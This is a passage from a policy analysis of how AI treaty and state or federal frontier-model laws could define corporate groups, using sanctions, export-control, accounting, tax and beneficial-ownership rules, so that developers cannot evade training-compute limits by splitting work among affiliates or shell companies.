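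RAISE also requires a large frontier developer to file a statement about its ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who own 50 percent or more.

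The developer must renew the filing every two years, and sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The state can charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or to correct false information. At that rate, a developer that lied about its owners for a year could owe $365,000, about a quarter of one percent of the cost of the training run. Anyone who knowingly submitted a false filing might also violate New York's general law against offering false documents to the state.

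The filing lists a developer's owners but not its subsidiaries or sister companies, so A would not have to name B or C. If A and E were both private and their founder held at least 5 percent of each, the founder would appear on both filings, and an official who compared them would find the connection. Once the companies were publicly traded, the filings would probably no longer show it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly 13 percent of Meta's shares but controls most of its votes, and RAISE does not specify whether votes count as an ownership interest.

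New York might be able to make executives of AI developers certify compliance without a new statute. RAISE puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcing its filing rules. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to certify each year that they materially comply with its cybersecurity rules, or to admit that they do not, and both the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must sign. RAISE authorises the new office to consider additional reporting requirements, and that power might cover a similar certification from AI developers.

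### The federal FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House has not passed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill's federal rules would displace state frontier safety laws, including those of California and New York and Illinois's SB 315.

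The bill has two size thresholds, both measured over the previous three years and both including affiliates:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ownership filing |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a federally licensed verifier at least every six months |

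Counting affiliates' spending addresses the objection Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated, that a developer could divide its budget among several companies. But the definition of an affiliate is flawed because it omits the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the California and New York laws. It covers only an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is under another's control or under common control with it through that intermediary. Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that a company owns directly but includes one it owns through a holding company.

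This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. A civil court might read the definition sensibly, but a criminal court applying the rule of lenity would have more reason to read it literally. Congress could correct it by copying California's definition.

Under the bill, the lead auditor signs the yearly audit, and a senior person at the licensed verifier signs each assessment, certifying that it is accurate and that the verifier has no conflict of interest. No executive of the developer certifies anything. A very large developer must give the verifier access to records, staff and systems, but its affiliates are not required to. To get affiliate B's logs, a verifier would have to go through developer A.

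The bill's ownership filing covers the same information as New York's, but developers would have to renew it every year, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day.

### Orders that bind every affiliate

Affiliates matter most in the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, each affiliate, their successors, and anyone else who knew of it and acted in concert with them. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the original model's weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's weights or outputs.

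These rules would close several of the routes described earlier. If the government ordered A to stop training a model, A could not pass the weights to B and continue training there. Even if the faulty definition excluded B as an affiliate, B would be bound once it knew about the order and worked with A. E would be bound on the same terms, whoever owned its shares.

The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day. A person who willfully broke one, or who willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could go to prison for up to ten years, the same maximum as for the lesser offence in section 906. An executive at A who told B to carry on would therefore commit a crime without having signed anything. The prosecutor would have to prove that the executive gave the instruction, whereas with a certification the prosecutor only has to prove that the executive knew the statement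 was false.

An emergency order would be a poor substitute for a treaty limit because the government must know about a model before it can name it in an order. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new findings. A treaty law could still reuse the list of people whom an order binds.

The bill could also limit a law implementing an AI treaty. Its emergency powers would be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's work on a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to that section of the bill. A general ceiling on training compute might not fall under this rule, but a careful drafter would include the reference anyway.

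The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and not legally binding. According to news reports, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so a promise by Google alone would not cover Alphabet's other companies. The accord's internal controls and audits would still be a useful basis for a group-wide certification.

### Who the provider is in Europe

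The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, but no officer has to certify the notification.

The words "has it developed" help in applying the law to corporate groups. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained that if one company has another develop a model and then puts it on the market itself, the first company is the provider. If A commissions a model from B, C or D and releases it, A is responsible whatever share it owns in the developer. No one has to prove that A controls the developer, because the duty depends on what A did. A treaty law could similarly require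 a certification from any company that trains a model or has one trained for it.

When several organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually considers the consortium's coordinator to be the provider, though it may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

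If three companies train a model in turn, each adding 0.4 × 10^26 operations, the second and third would each add more than a third of the compute already used. A company that added 0.3 × 10^26 operations to a model already trained with 1.0 × 10^26 would add less than a third, even though it had used three times the EU's own compute threshold.

Putting a model on the market is a poor trigger for a limit on training, because a developer that trained a model for its own research and never released it in Europe would mostly fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent of "their" worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a parent's income. For other offences, the Act bases the largest fines on the turnover of the "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a whole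 corporate group.

### Counting a divided run as one project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) contains the clearest proposal for combining companies' training compute. It defines a developer as the entity that creates a model, and adds that one developer can include several legal entities "in formal partnership". According to a footnote, this is meant to prevent several companies from formally collaborating on a model while each stays below a threshold.

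Casper and colleagues' first principle is that a developer should count all the technical costs and compute that go into a project, including artificial training data, discarded versions and any "teacher" model used to train the final one. In the earlier example, A, B and C reach 1.05 × 10^26 only if the total includes C's artificial data and 0.10 × 10^26 of repeated work. This principle counts both, so the group is over the limit. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would leave out repeated work and so put the group at 0.95 × 10^26.

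The definitions give different results when three companies each put 0.4 × 10^26 operations into one model under a written contract:

| Text | Who can be the developer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 and RAISE | A person, including a "group of persons acting in concert" | One developer with 1.2 × 10^26 |
| SB 53 | A person, with no definition of the word | Probably three companies, none of them covered |
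| FRONTIER Act | An entity, with no definition of the word | Probably three companies, none of them covered |
| Casper and colleagues | Legal entities in formal partnership | One developer with 1.2 × 10^26 |

Casper and colleagues' definition does not clearly apply to companies that split development without a written contract. A footnote limits its protection against split development to cases with "a contractual agreement to do so", and companies evading a treaty would avoid writing one. The definition may also miss the easiest case, a parent company directing its subsidiary, because that requires no contract or partnership. A law could fix this by counting affiliates as one developer whether or not they have an agreement.

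"Acting in concert" works better against a secret arrangement, since a prosecutor could prove it from messages, payments or weights that passed between the companies. The phrase would also exclude an innocent company that downloaded a published model and trained it further. But such a group has no chief executive, so someone would have to decide which of the three companies signs. A criminal law would also need to define the phrase more carefully than SB 1047 or RAISE does.

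Casper and colleagues also exempt openly available resources that a developer gets for free, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. A developer could abuse this by publishing a half-trained model and letting another company continue training it. They therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

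A developer could wait seven months. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, the estimate Scher and Thiergart cited, then repeating the work already done would take only a little over half the compute by the end of the wait. Rivals could also use the published weights. So this route would put a leading developer at a disadvantage, but it would matter less to two companies that cared more about reaching a capability than about keeping it to themselves.

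### What a treaty law would have to add

Together, these texts contain wording that addresses most of the problems with company B. A treaty law could count affiliates' money and compute together, require the parent to pay when the subsidiary cannot, and keep any order to stop training in force when the weights are transferred. It could also adopt Europe's rule that a company is responsible for a model it has someone else train.

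None of the texts requires one person to certify for several companies. Under SB 1047, the signer would have certified for only one developer. New York requires a developer to file information about its owners, but not to list the companies it owns. A group certification like the one drafted earlier would have to include that list, or an official reading A's filing would not learn that B exists.

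The state laws also depend on a connection with the state. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that B trained in Ireland and kept there. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no such express limit and may apply outside California, but a foreign subsidiary would probably contest its application.

F, the cloud firm, would escape too. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. But the bill set the same minimum cluster capacity as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, about three times what F needs.

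The American texts all leave it uncertain whether A's revenue counts for C and D, whether an emergency order to A binds them as affiliates, and whether a court could make A pay their fines. The answers depend on whether A controls C and D or is affiliated with them, and none of the texts defines control.

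## Which companies count as part of the group

The AI laws that count affiliates do not define "control", but lawmakers in other fields have spent decades deciding which companies belong to the same group. An ownership test includes a company once the group owns a set share of it, often half. A control test includes it once another company or person can direct it, whatever share they own. The choice of test determines whether A's chief executive makes a false certification by leaving C, D or E off the list of group members.

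### How the US Treasury counts to 50 percent

American sanctions freeze the property of people and companies on a list kept by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. A listed person could try to avoid this by moving money into a new, unlisted company. OFAC therefore treats an unlisted company as blocked if listed persons own 50 percent or more of it. Since August 2014 it has added their stakes together, so a company is blocked if one listed person owns 30 percent and another owns 20 percent, even if the two have no connection to each other.

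Ownership often runs through other companies. In its published answers, OFAC counts an indirect stake only if it runs through a company that listed persons own at least half of. It then counts that company's whole stake, without multiplying the percentages. Suppose X is a listed person:

- X owns 50 percent of company M, and M owns 50 percent of company N. Multiplying would give X 25 percent of N. OFAC treats M as blocked and counts M's full 50 percent, so N is blocked too.
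- X owns 49 percent each of companies Q and R, and Q and R each own half of company S. Multiplying would give X 49 percent of S. OFAC counts nothing, because neither Q nor R is blocked.

The method can therefore cover companies far down a chain of ownership. If X owned half of a company that owned half of another, and so on for five links, the last company would be blocked even though X's economic interest in it was about 3 percent. But an owner who holds only 49 percent of the first company avoids the rule.

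A treaty law could apply the rule for listed persons to certifying developers instead. Suppose three rival developers each hold 20 percent of a joint laboratory, too little to bring it into any one developer's group, and outside investors hold the rest. If the law added the three stakes together, the laboratory would belong to all three groups, and each chief executive would have to list it. Otherwise the rivals could carry out a joint training run in a company that none of their certifications covered.

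OFAC's rule counts only ownership. If a listed person runs a company but owns 10 percent of it, the company is not blocked, though OFAC can list it by name, and Americans may not enter into contracts that the listed person signs. Under this approach, D would be outside A's group even though A appoints D's chief executive.

### Ownership or control in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom use both kinds of test in their sanctions, and meeting either one is enough. Akin's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the EU changed its ownership threshold from "more than 50%" to "50% or more", the threshold the United States uses. An evenly split joint venture like C meets the new threshold but not the old one.

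Export Compliance Daily's *EU Aligns With OFAC's 50% Rule, Expands Sanctions Control Test* (2024) reported the law firm Akin's view that a listed person who is the largest shareholder may control a company while owning less than half of it. The EU Council's example was a shareholder with 40 percent, the same stake A has in D. Akin warned that the same reasoning could apply to someone with 10 percent if every other shareholder had less.

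A test of control based on the largest shareholder could easily give the wrong answer for an AI company. It would have identified Microsoft as controlling OpenAI's for-profit company after the October 2025 restructuring, because Microsoft held about 27 percent and OpenAI's nonprofit about 26 percent, even though the nonprofit appointed the board.

In the EU, a company can rebut the presumption that comes with ownership by a listed person if it shows that the person does not control the funds and would not benefit from them, according to the EU Sanctions Compliance Helpdesk. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026) reported a ruling that an authority can put a company on a national list only if it has "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence that a listed person owns, holds or controls the assets; a "link" to that person is not enough.

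The UK government's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) sets out Britain's test. A person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or have the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board. A person also counts as owning or controlling a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by whatever means, get its affairs run as they wished.

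This wording covers power that nobody has used. In the government's worked example, the founder of a company is sanctioned, transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. The associates run the company without consulting him, but an older deed still lets him replace most of the board by written notice. The government sees good reason to believe that he could still control the company. The founder of an AI developer could likewise transfer a training company to three associates and keep the power to replace most of its board.

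English courts have disagreed about how far hypothetical power extends. A&O Shearman's *Losing control* describes the Court of Appeal's October 2023 judgment in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*. The bank was a subsidiary of Russia's central bank, and the court considered that President Putin, who is under British sanctions, controlled it because he could "call the shots". The judges recognised that on this reasoning he could be deemed to control everything in Russia. Their remarks on control did not bind later courts, because the outcome of the case did not depend on them.

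Six weeks later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, the High Court read the test as covering influence that a person already has. Putin might have been able to take control of Litasco, a private oil trader, but he had not done so. On the wider reading, he would count as controlling companies he had never heard of. The government also issued guidance against the wider reading, saying that it does not presume an official controls a private company just because the company is based in a country whose economy that official helps to run.

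When deciding which companies belong to a group, a treaty law should count shares that a government owns but exclude power that someone has only through public office. Some member states can, in practice, direct any company on their territory. If that power counted, all the developers in such a state would become one group with the government at its head, and no chief executive could honestly sign for it.

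In June 2024, in another case, *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank*, the High Court divided control into four kinds: having a legal right to control, giving the orders without a legal right, having the legal means to obtain control, and being able to exercise control if one wished. An AI law could define the first three, and would be safer leaving the fourth out of any criminal offence.

The British government asked firms what the test costs them. *Ownership and control*, a summary of the 42 responses by Britain's sanctions office, OFSI, reports that costs rise when firms have to judge control from limited information, because they do extra checks, pay outside lawyers and delay decisions. Those firms are mostly outsiders trying to work out who controls a customer. A's chief executive already knows whether A can appoint D's chief executive, so cost is a weaker objection to using the test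 in a certification, except in cases like E.

Britain also differs from the United States and the EU in not automatically adding listed persons' stakes together, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The government is considering adding them together and moving to a threshold of "50% or more".

### The Affiliates Rule

American export controls adopted an ownership test in 2025. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Before the change, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. BIS drew the same line between branches and subsidiaries in its 2024 proposal on AI reporting.

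Kharon, a firm that sells ownership screening, found that some companies formed subsidiaries after they were listed. Two new subsidiaries of the chip designer Shanghai Biren appeared after its listing in October 2023. About five weeks after the United States listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary with paid-in capital of $63 million, enough to rent about 45 percent of the chip time for a training run of 10^26 operations at the price used earlier. Kharon did not show that any of these companies had bought restricted technology, but the subsidiaries, unlike their parents, were free to do so.

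BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that its old standard let listed companies evade controls by creating new companies, which BIS then had to keep publishing rules to add. Under the Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company also apply to any foreign company that listed companies together own 50 percent or more of, directly or indirectly. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third, so the rule covers the third company and any foreign company that it owns half of.

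The more useful part of the rule for an AI treaty covers exporters who know that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. Before proceeding, they must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. An exporter that breaks the rule is liable even if it acted in good faith. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025) notes that the exporter's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty, and that knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability". An AI law could define a signer's knowledge the same way, so that an executive who strongly suspected that D was training a model could not avoid liability by declining to ask.

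Below 50 percent ownership, the restrictions do not apply automatically, but BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks. BIS can also list a company by name, whatever its ownership. A company owned 50 percent or more can ask BIS to exclude it. Morgan Lewis reads the rule to mean that reorganising or diluting a stake will not protect affiliates, but a listed company that cuts its stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent does remove it from the automatic rule.

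Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the rule "extremely egregious" and that one trade lawyer expected listed companies to restructure to escape it. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) described the suspension as one of Washington's main concessions in a trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that the extended truce ends the same day.

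The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, so there is almost no evidence of how well it works. Its suspension shows that governments can trade away the definition of a group. If an AI treaty left that definition to each member's regulations, one government could narrow it in return for something unrelated. Drafters should therefore put the definition in the treaty. It should also cover domestic companies, since the Affiliates Rule reaches only foreign ones. Some chip controls instead use a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based.

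### Groups in company accounts

Accountants already decide every year which companies belong to a group, and auditors check the result. Under IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, one company controls another if it has all of these:

- power over the activities that most affect the other company's returns
- exposure to returns that vary with the other company's performance
- the ability to use that power to affect those returns

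The standard requires no particular shareholding. In one of its examples, which is close to D, an investor holds 40 percent of the votes and twelve others hold 5 percent each. A shareholder agreement lets the first investor hire and dismiss the managers and set their pay. That right is enough to give the investor power, even if the investor has never used it. Returns also include benefits such as access to proprietary knowledge, so a parent that took a trained model instead of dividends could still meet the second condition.

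If C's main decisions need both owners' agreement, the owners have joint control and neither consolidates C. Each normally shows its stake as a single investment. E is outside the group because A holds no stake in it, and the founder, as an individual, usually publishes no consolidated accounts that would include it.

American rules start from a majority of votes, but have an additional test for companies where votes mean little. Accountants tightened the rules in 2003, after Enron had kept debts off its books by using partnerships with very little outside money. The additional test applies to a "variable interest entity", which is roughly a company whose owners have put too little money at risk to support it, or lack the usual powers of owners. A business must consolidate such an entity if it directs the activities most important to the entity's economic performance and could bear significant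 losses or receive significant gains from it.

Deciding whether a company is part of a group can take a lot of judgement, as with Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta put the project into a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture is paying for about $27 billion of buildings, power equipment and cooling. Meta manages the construction, leases the whole campus and has guaranteed part of the campus's value if Meta leaves early. In its filings, Meta treats the venture as a variable interest entity but does not consolidate it, saying that it does not direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance.

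A certification limited to "consolidated subsidiaries" would therefore leave out the company that owns Hyperion. This matters little for a training limit as long as Meta launches the runs there, because those runs are Meta's own. It would matter much more if the venture also bought the chips and employed the researchers. The accounting test depends on who controls the money a company makes, but applying a treaty requires knowing who can start and stop a training run.

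Another weakness of the accounting test is that it lets accountants leave out subsidiaries too small to matter to investors. A training run at the limit costs $140 million, about 0.07 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, so a subsidiary that did one might be left out. An AI law that borrowed the test would have to remove that exemption.

### Groups in tax law

The global minimum tax, agreed through the OECD in 2021, removes it. The tax sets a floor of 15 percent on the profits of groups with revenue of at least €750 million, and defines the group by the ultimate parent's consolidated accounts. A subsidiary that accountants omitted because of its size still counts. The rules also cover joint ventures that the parent does not consolidate, if it owns at least 50 percent of them and records its share as a single investment. The tax calculation then treats the venture as a separate group. C would fall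 under this rule regardless of who runs it. D would count only if A consolidated it.

The United States uses several tax groups with different thresholds. The "controlled group" rules limit how often related companies can claim certain tax benefits. Under these rules, a parent and subsidiary are in the same group if the parent owns at least 80 percent of the subsidiary. Two sister companies are also in the same group if five or fewer people together own more than half of each, counting only the smaller of each person's two stakes. Suppose A's founder holds 60 percent of the votes in A and 55 percent in E. The overlap is 55 percent, so A and E are in one group. If instead the founder has 60 percent of A and 30 percent of E, and a co-founder has 5 percent of A and 40 percent of E, they control both companies together, but the overlap is only 30 + 5 = 35 percent, so A and E fail the test.

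For the research tax credit, Congress lowered the 80 percent ownership threshold to more than 50 percent and treats the whole controlled group as one taxpayer, so American law already adds up research spending by companies with a common owner. An AI law could add up training compute the same way.

Tax law uses a different threshold to determine when American shareholders owe tax on the profits of a foreign company they own. The company is a "controlled foreign corporation" if Americans who each hold at least 10 percent together hold more than 50 percent, by votes or value. C meets this test if its other owner is American, because the two stakes add up to 100 percent, but not if the other owner is foreign, because the American stake is then exactly 50 percent.

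### Companies B to F under each test

The table assumes that A is the ultimate parent, that A has a contractual right to appoint D's chief executive, and that the control test treats two companies as one group if the same person controls both. The last column shows the likely result under IFRS 10.

| Company | At least 50 percent | More than 50 percent | Control, including common control | A's consolidated accounts |
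| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, wholly owned | In | In | In | In |
| C, 50 percent, run by A | In | Out | Probably in | Out if the partner must agree to the main decisions |
| D, 40 percent, A appoints the chief executive | Out | Out | In | Probably in |
| E, no shares, same founder | Out | Out | In | Out |
| F, unrelated cloud firm | Out | Out | Out | Out |

If the law counts a company as part of a developer's group only when the developer owns more than half of it, two developers can each own exactly half of a training company and both leave it off their lists. That alone makes "at least 50 percent" the better wording, even though both owners would then have to list the company.

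Both ownership tests leave D out, and lowering the threshold to 40 percent would not solve the problem, because A could then sell another 1 percent. A control test covers D because A's influence comes from its contract and code. The test would be harder to apply if A had no written right and D's directors just followed A's advice.

The ownership columns exclude E because those tests start from A. The tests would include E if they started from the founder and counted votes. The law needs to count votes as well as value, because otherwise founders whose shares carry extra votes would escape it.

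No version of these tests puts F in the group, and none should. If A secretly directs the shell company that rents F's chips, a control test covers that company, but an ownership test probably doesn't, because its shares are in someone else's name.

### What companies do near a threshold

When Congress began taxing controlled foreign corporations in the early 1960s, some American companies tried to avoid the tax by giving foreign investors half the votes in their subsidiaries. Garlock, a manufacturer, had its Panamanian subsidiary issue preferred shares that carried half the votes. The Treasury's regulations disregard a formal shift of voting power if the American shareholders keep real control. The Tax Court ruled against Garlock in 1972 because the investors had little reason to vote against it. Three years later, another company, CCA, won a similar case over its Swiss subsidiary because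 the court accepted that the outside shareholders' votes were real. An anti-avoidance rule can defeat a sham, but these rulings took about a decade and required the court to study each deal closely.

In April 2018, OFAC put the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska on its sanctions list, along with several companies he controlled, including En+, the parent of the aluminium producer Rusal. To get En+ off the list, he agreed with OFAC to reduce his holding from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. The terms also limited his own votes to 35 percent, required a majority of independent directors, and committed En+ and Rusal to continuing audits, reports and certifications to OFAC. En+ and Rusal came off the list in January 2019, although press reports said that Deripaska and his allies together would still own more than half of En+.

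OFAC could impose those extra terms because En+ was on the list by name and needed permission to leave it. A company covered only because of its owner's percentage stake needs no permission and leaves once the owner sells enough shares. A treaty law could close that gap by requiring a developer to notify the regulator, perhaps 90 days before any company with AI chips or model weights leaves the group, and to show that nobody in the group can still direct that company.

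American banks responded faster to a rule that depended on a contract. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, issued guidance that applied many of its rules to foreign affiliates whose debts an American parent had guaranteed. By 2014, large banks had removed the guarantees from many of their foreign affiliates' swaps, and much of that trading was outside those rules, although the people, the parent and most of the business relationships had not changed.

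In 2016 the CFTC responded by creating a category called the "foreign consolidated subsidiary" in its rules on collateral for certain swaps. A subsidiary fell into this category if its accounts were combined with those of an American ultimate parent, whether or not a guarantee existed. To escape, a bank would have had to give up enough control of the subsidiary to stop combining their accounts, which is much harder than deleting a guarantee clause. The CFTC proposed using the category more widely, but in 2020, under new leadership, it chose a narrower one that excluded subsidiaries already under the Federal Reserve's group-wide supervision.

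These cases suggest that an AI law should base group membership on something a company would be reluctant to give up. For a developer, that would be the power to start or stop a training run, or to take the finished model.

### Combining a fixed line with a control test

A fixed ownership percentage suits a criminal law because the signer can work out which companies count, and the defence has little ambiguity to argue over under the rule of lenity. It also tells a developer exactly how much of D it can own without D counting as part of the group. A control test is much harder to plan around, but honest signers may disagree about how it applies.

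Banking law offers a compromise. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, an investor with 25 percent or more of any class of a bank's voting shares is conclusively treated as controlling the bank. For smaller stakes, the Federal Reserve adopted presumptions in 2020 that the investor can rebut. The larger the stake, the fewer directors, shared managers and business dealings the investor can have before the Fed presumes control. An AI law could similarly presume control when a developer owns at least 10 percent of a company and also supplies its training code, its chief executive or most of its chips. D would meet that test. A large investor that also sold computing power to a developer might meet it too, and would then have to show that someone else appointed the board and decided what to train.

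A combined rule might define the group this way:

1. A company belongs to the group if the group's members, or the people who control the ultimate parent, hold 50 percent or more of its votes or value. Their stakes are added together, and a stake held through a company in the group counts in full.
2. It belongs if the ultimate parent's accounts include it, or would include it if it were larger.
3. It belongs if the ultimate parent, or a person who controls the ultimate parent, can direct its training, including through a right that they have not yet used.
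4. It belongs if it would have met one of these conditions but for a step taken mainly to avoid them.

The penalties should depend on the condition. If A's chief executive knowingly left B or C off the list, that would be a crime, because the facts are in a register. For the third and fourth conditions, the executive could instead have a duty to list every doubtful company with the facts that made it doubtful, and the regulator would decide whether it belonged. The executive would commit a crime only by knowingly hiding a company or those facts. This follows the idea behind the Affiliates Rule that someone who cannot settle the question must take it to the government before going ahead.

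The fourth condition is the weakest because proving why a company sold shares can take years, as it did in Garlock's case, while a training run at the limit can finish in 90 days. It would mainly help when the other evidence is already strong, such as a sale of 11 percent of C in the month before C began to train. The regulator could also treat a company as still in the group until it had ruled on the sale, so that delay would not help the developer.

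Covering E still requires a separate duty on the founder, because A's chief executive can list E as a company with the same controlling person but cannot inspect it. The law could require anyone who controls a certifying developer to name every other company they control that owns or rents AI chips, and to certify for those companies personally.

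## Finding the people behind a company

A founder who wants to train in secret will not disclose the training company and will probably put its shares in someone else's name. The ownership and control tests both work only if officials know who the owners are. If the shell company that rents F's chips appears to belong to a stranger, A's chief executive can leave it off the list with little risk.

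### The 25 percent line and substantial control

A company's legal owner is whoever is listed in its share register, which can be another company. Its beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives the usual definition of a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25 percent of the shares, votes or other ownership interests, or who controls or benefits from the company in another way.

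The American definition comes from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1201* (2024), an analysis of a state bill that borrowed the definition, sets out its two parts. One is the 25 percent threshold. The other is "substantial control", which any of these people has:

- a senior officer of the company
- someone who can appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board
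- someone who directs, or has substantial influence over, important decisions such as major spending
- someone with any other form of substantial control

The second part of the definition matters more for AI developers. Suppose A's founder controls A's votes but owns only 20 percent of its value, and A owns 40 percent of D. The founder's economic share of D is 8 percent, which is below the threshold. But A can appoint D's chief executive, so the founder has substantial control of D and counts as a beneficial owner. Without the second part, five friends could also each hold a fifth of a company and none of them would have to be named.

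A senior officer always counts under the definition, so a shell company with one hired director can file that director's name and the form will look complete.

### Nominees and layers

A nominee is a person who holds shares or a directorship on someone else's instructions. Many firms that set up companies also sell nominee services. A private contract usually records who gives the instructions, but the public register does not include that contract.

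Companies can also be owned in layers, with a shell company belonging to a second company abroad, which belongs to a third in another country. In the 2021 Act, Congress compared this to Russian nesting dolls, because each time investigators obtain the ownership records they find another company and have to start again. If each request to a foreign government takes two months, three made in turn take six. A 90-day training run that began on the day of the first request would end about three months before the last answer arrived.

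Mondaq's *Malta's Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026* explains that since July 2026 Maltese companies have had to take reasonable steps to identify kinds of control that a list of shareholders doesn't show, such as shareholder agreements, pledged shares that carry votes, and one person's control of shares held by relatives. This should improve the filings of companies that want to comply, but nominee directors will not try to identify the people who hired them.

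### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

The best evidence on how easily an owner can hide comes from an experiment in *Global Shell Games*. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that form companies follow the international rule that they must identify their customers. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

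The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the baseline version the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement, which is prone to bribery. In the terrorism version he came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality.

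A firm complied fully if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity document, about 26 percent asked only for uncertified ones, about a quarter asked for certified copies, and the rest turned the customer away.

| Email | Offered a company with no documents | Asked for certified documents | Refused | Did not reply |
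| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offer to pay extra | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Emails that signaled an obvious corruption risk hardly changed the share of anonymous offers, and firms became less likely to ask for certified documents. Emails that signaled a terrorism risk cut anonymous offers by more than a third, though about one in 18 still produced one. Firms that didn't reply were seldom politely refusing, since more than 90 percent of those that had never answered also ignored a later email asking only whether they were still in business.

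In the international sample, a customer had to approach 12 firms on average to get an offer of an anonymous company. The average was about 25 in tax havens and about 8 in rich countries. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and five other places never made such an offer. American firms were among the worst, and only 10 of the 1,722 in the separate US sample asked for notarised documents. Findley and his co-authors attributed the tax havens' better results to licensing and inspection, which many of them had adopted under foreign pressure and the United States had not.

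The researchers didn't buy any companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. They found the firms through Google searches, which may have missed the most discreet ones. Even so, a developer who wanted twenty anonymous companies to use for renting chips from twenty cloud providers could expect to get them by sending only about 240 emails.

### Ten years later

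The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) reported in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10 percent of about 5,400 approaches produced an offer that required no documents, compared with 8.7 percent in the first round. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, and the researchers thought the differences might be too small to rely on. But they found no sign that a decade of stricter rules had made anonymous companies harder to get.

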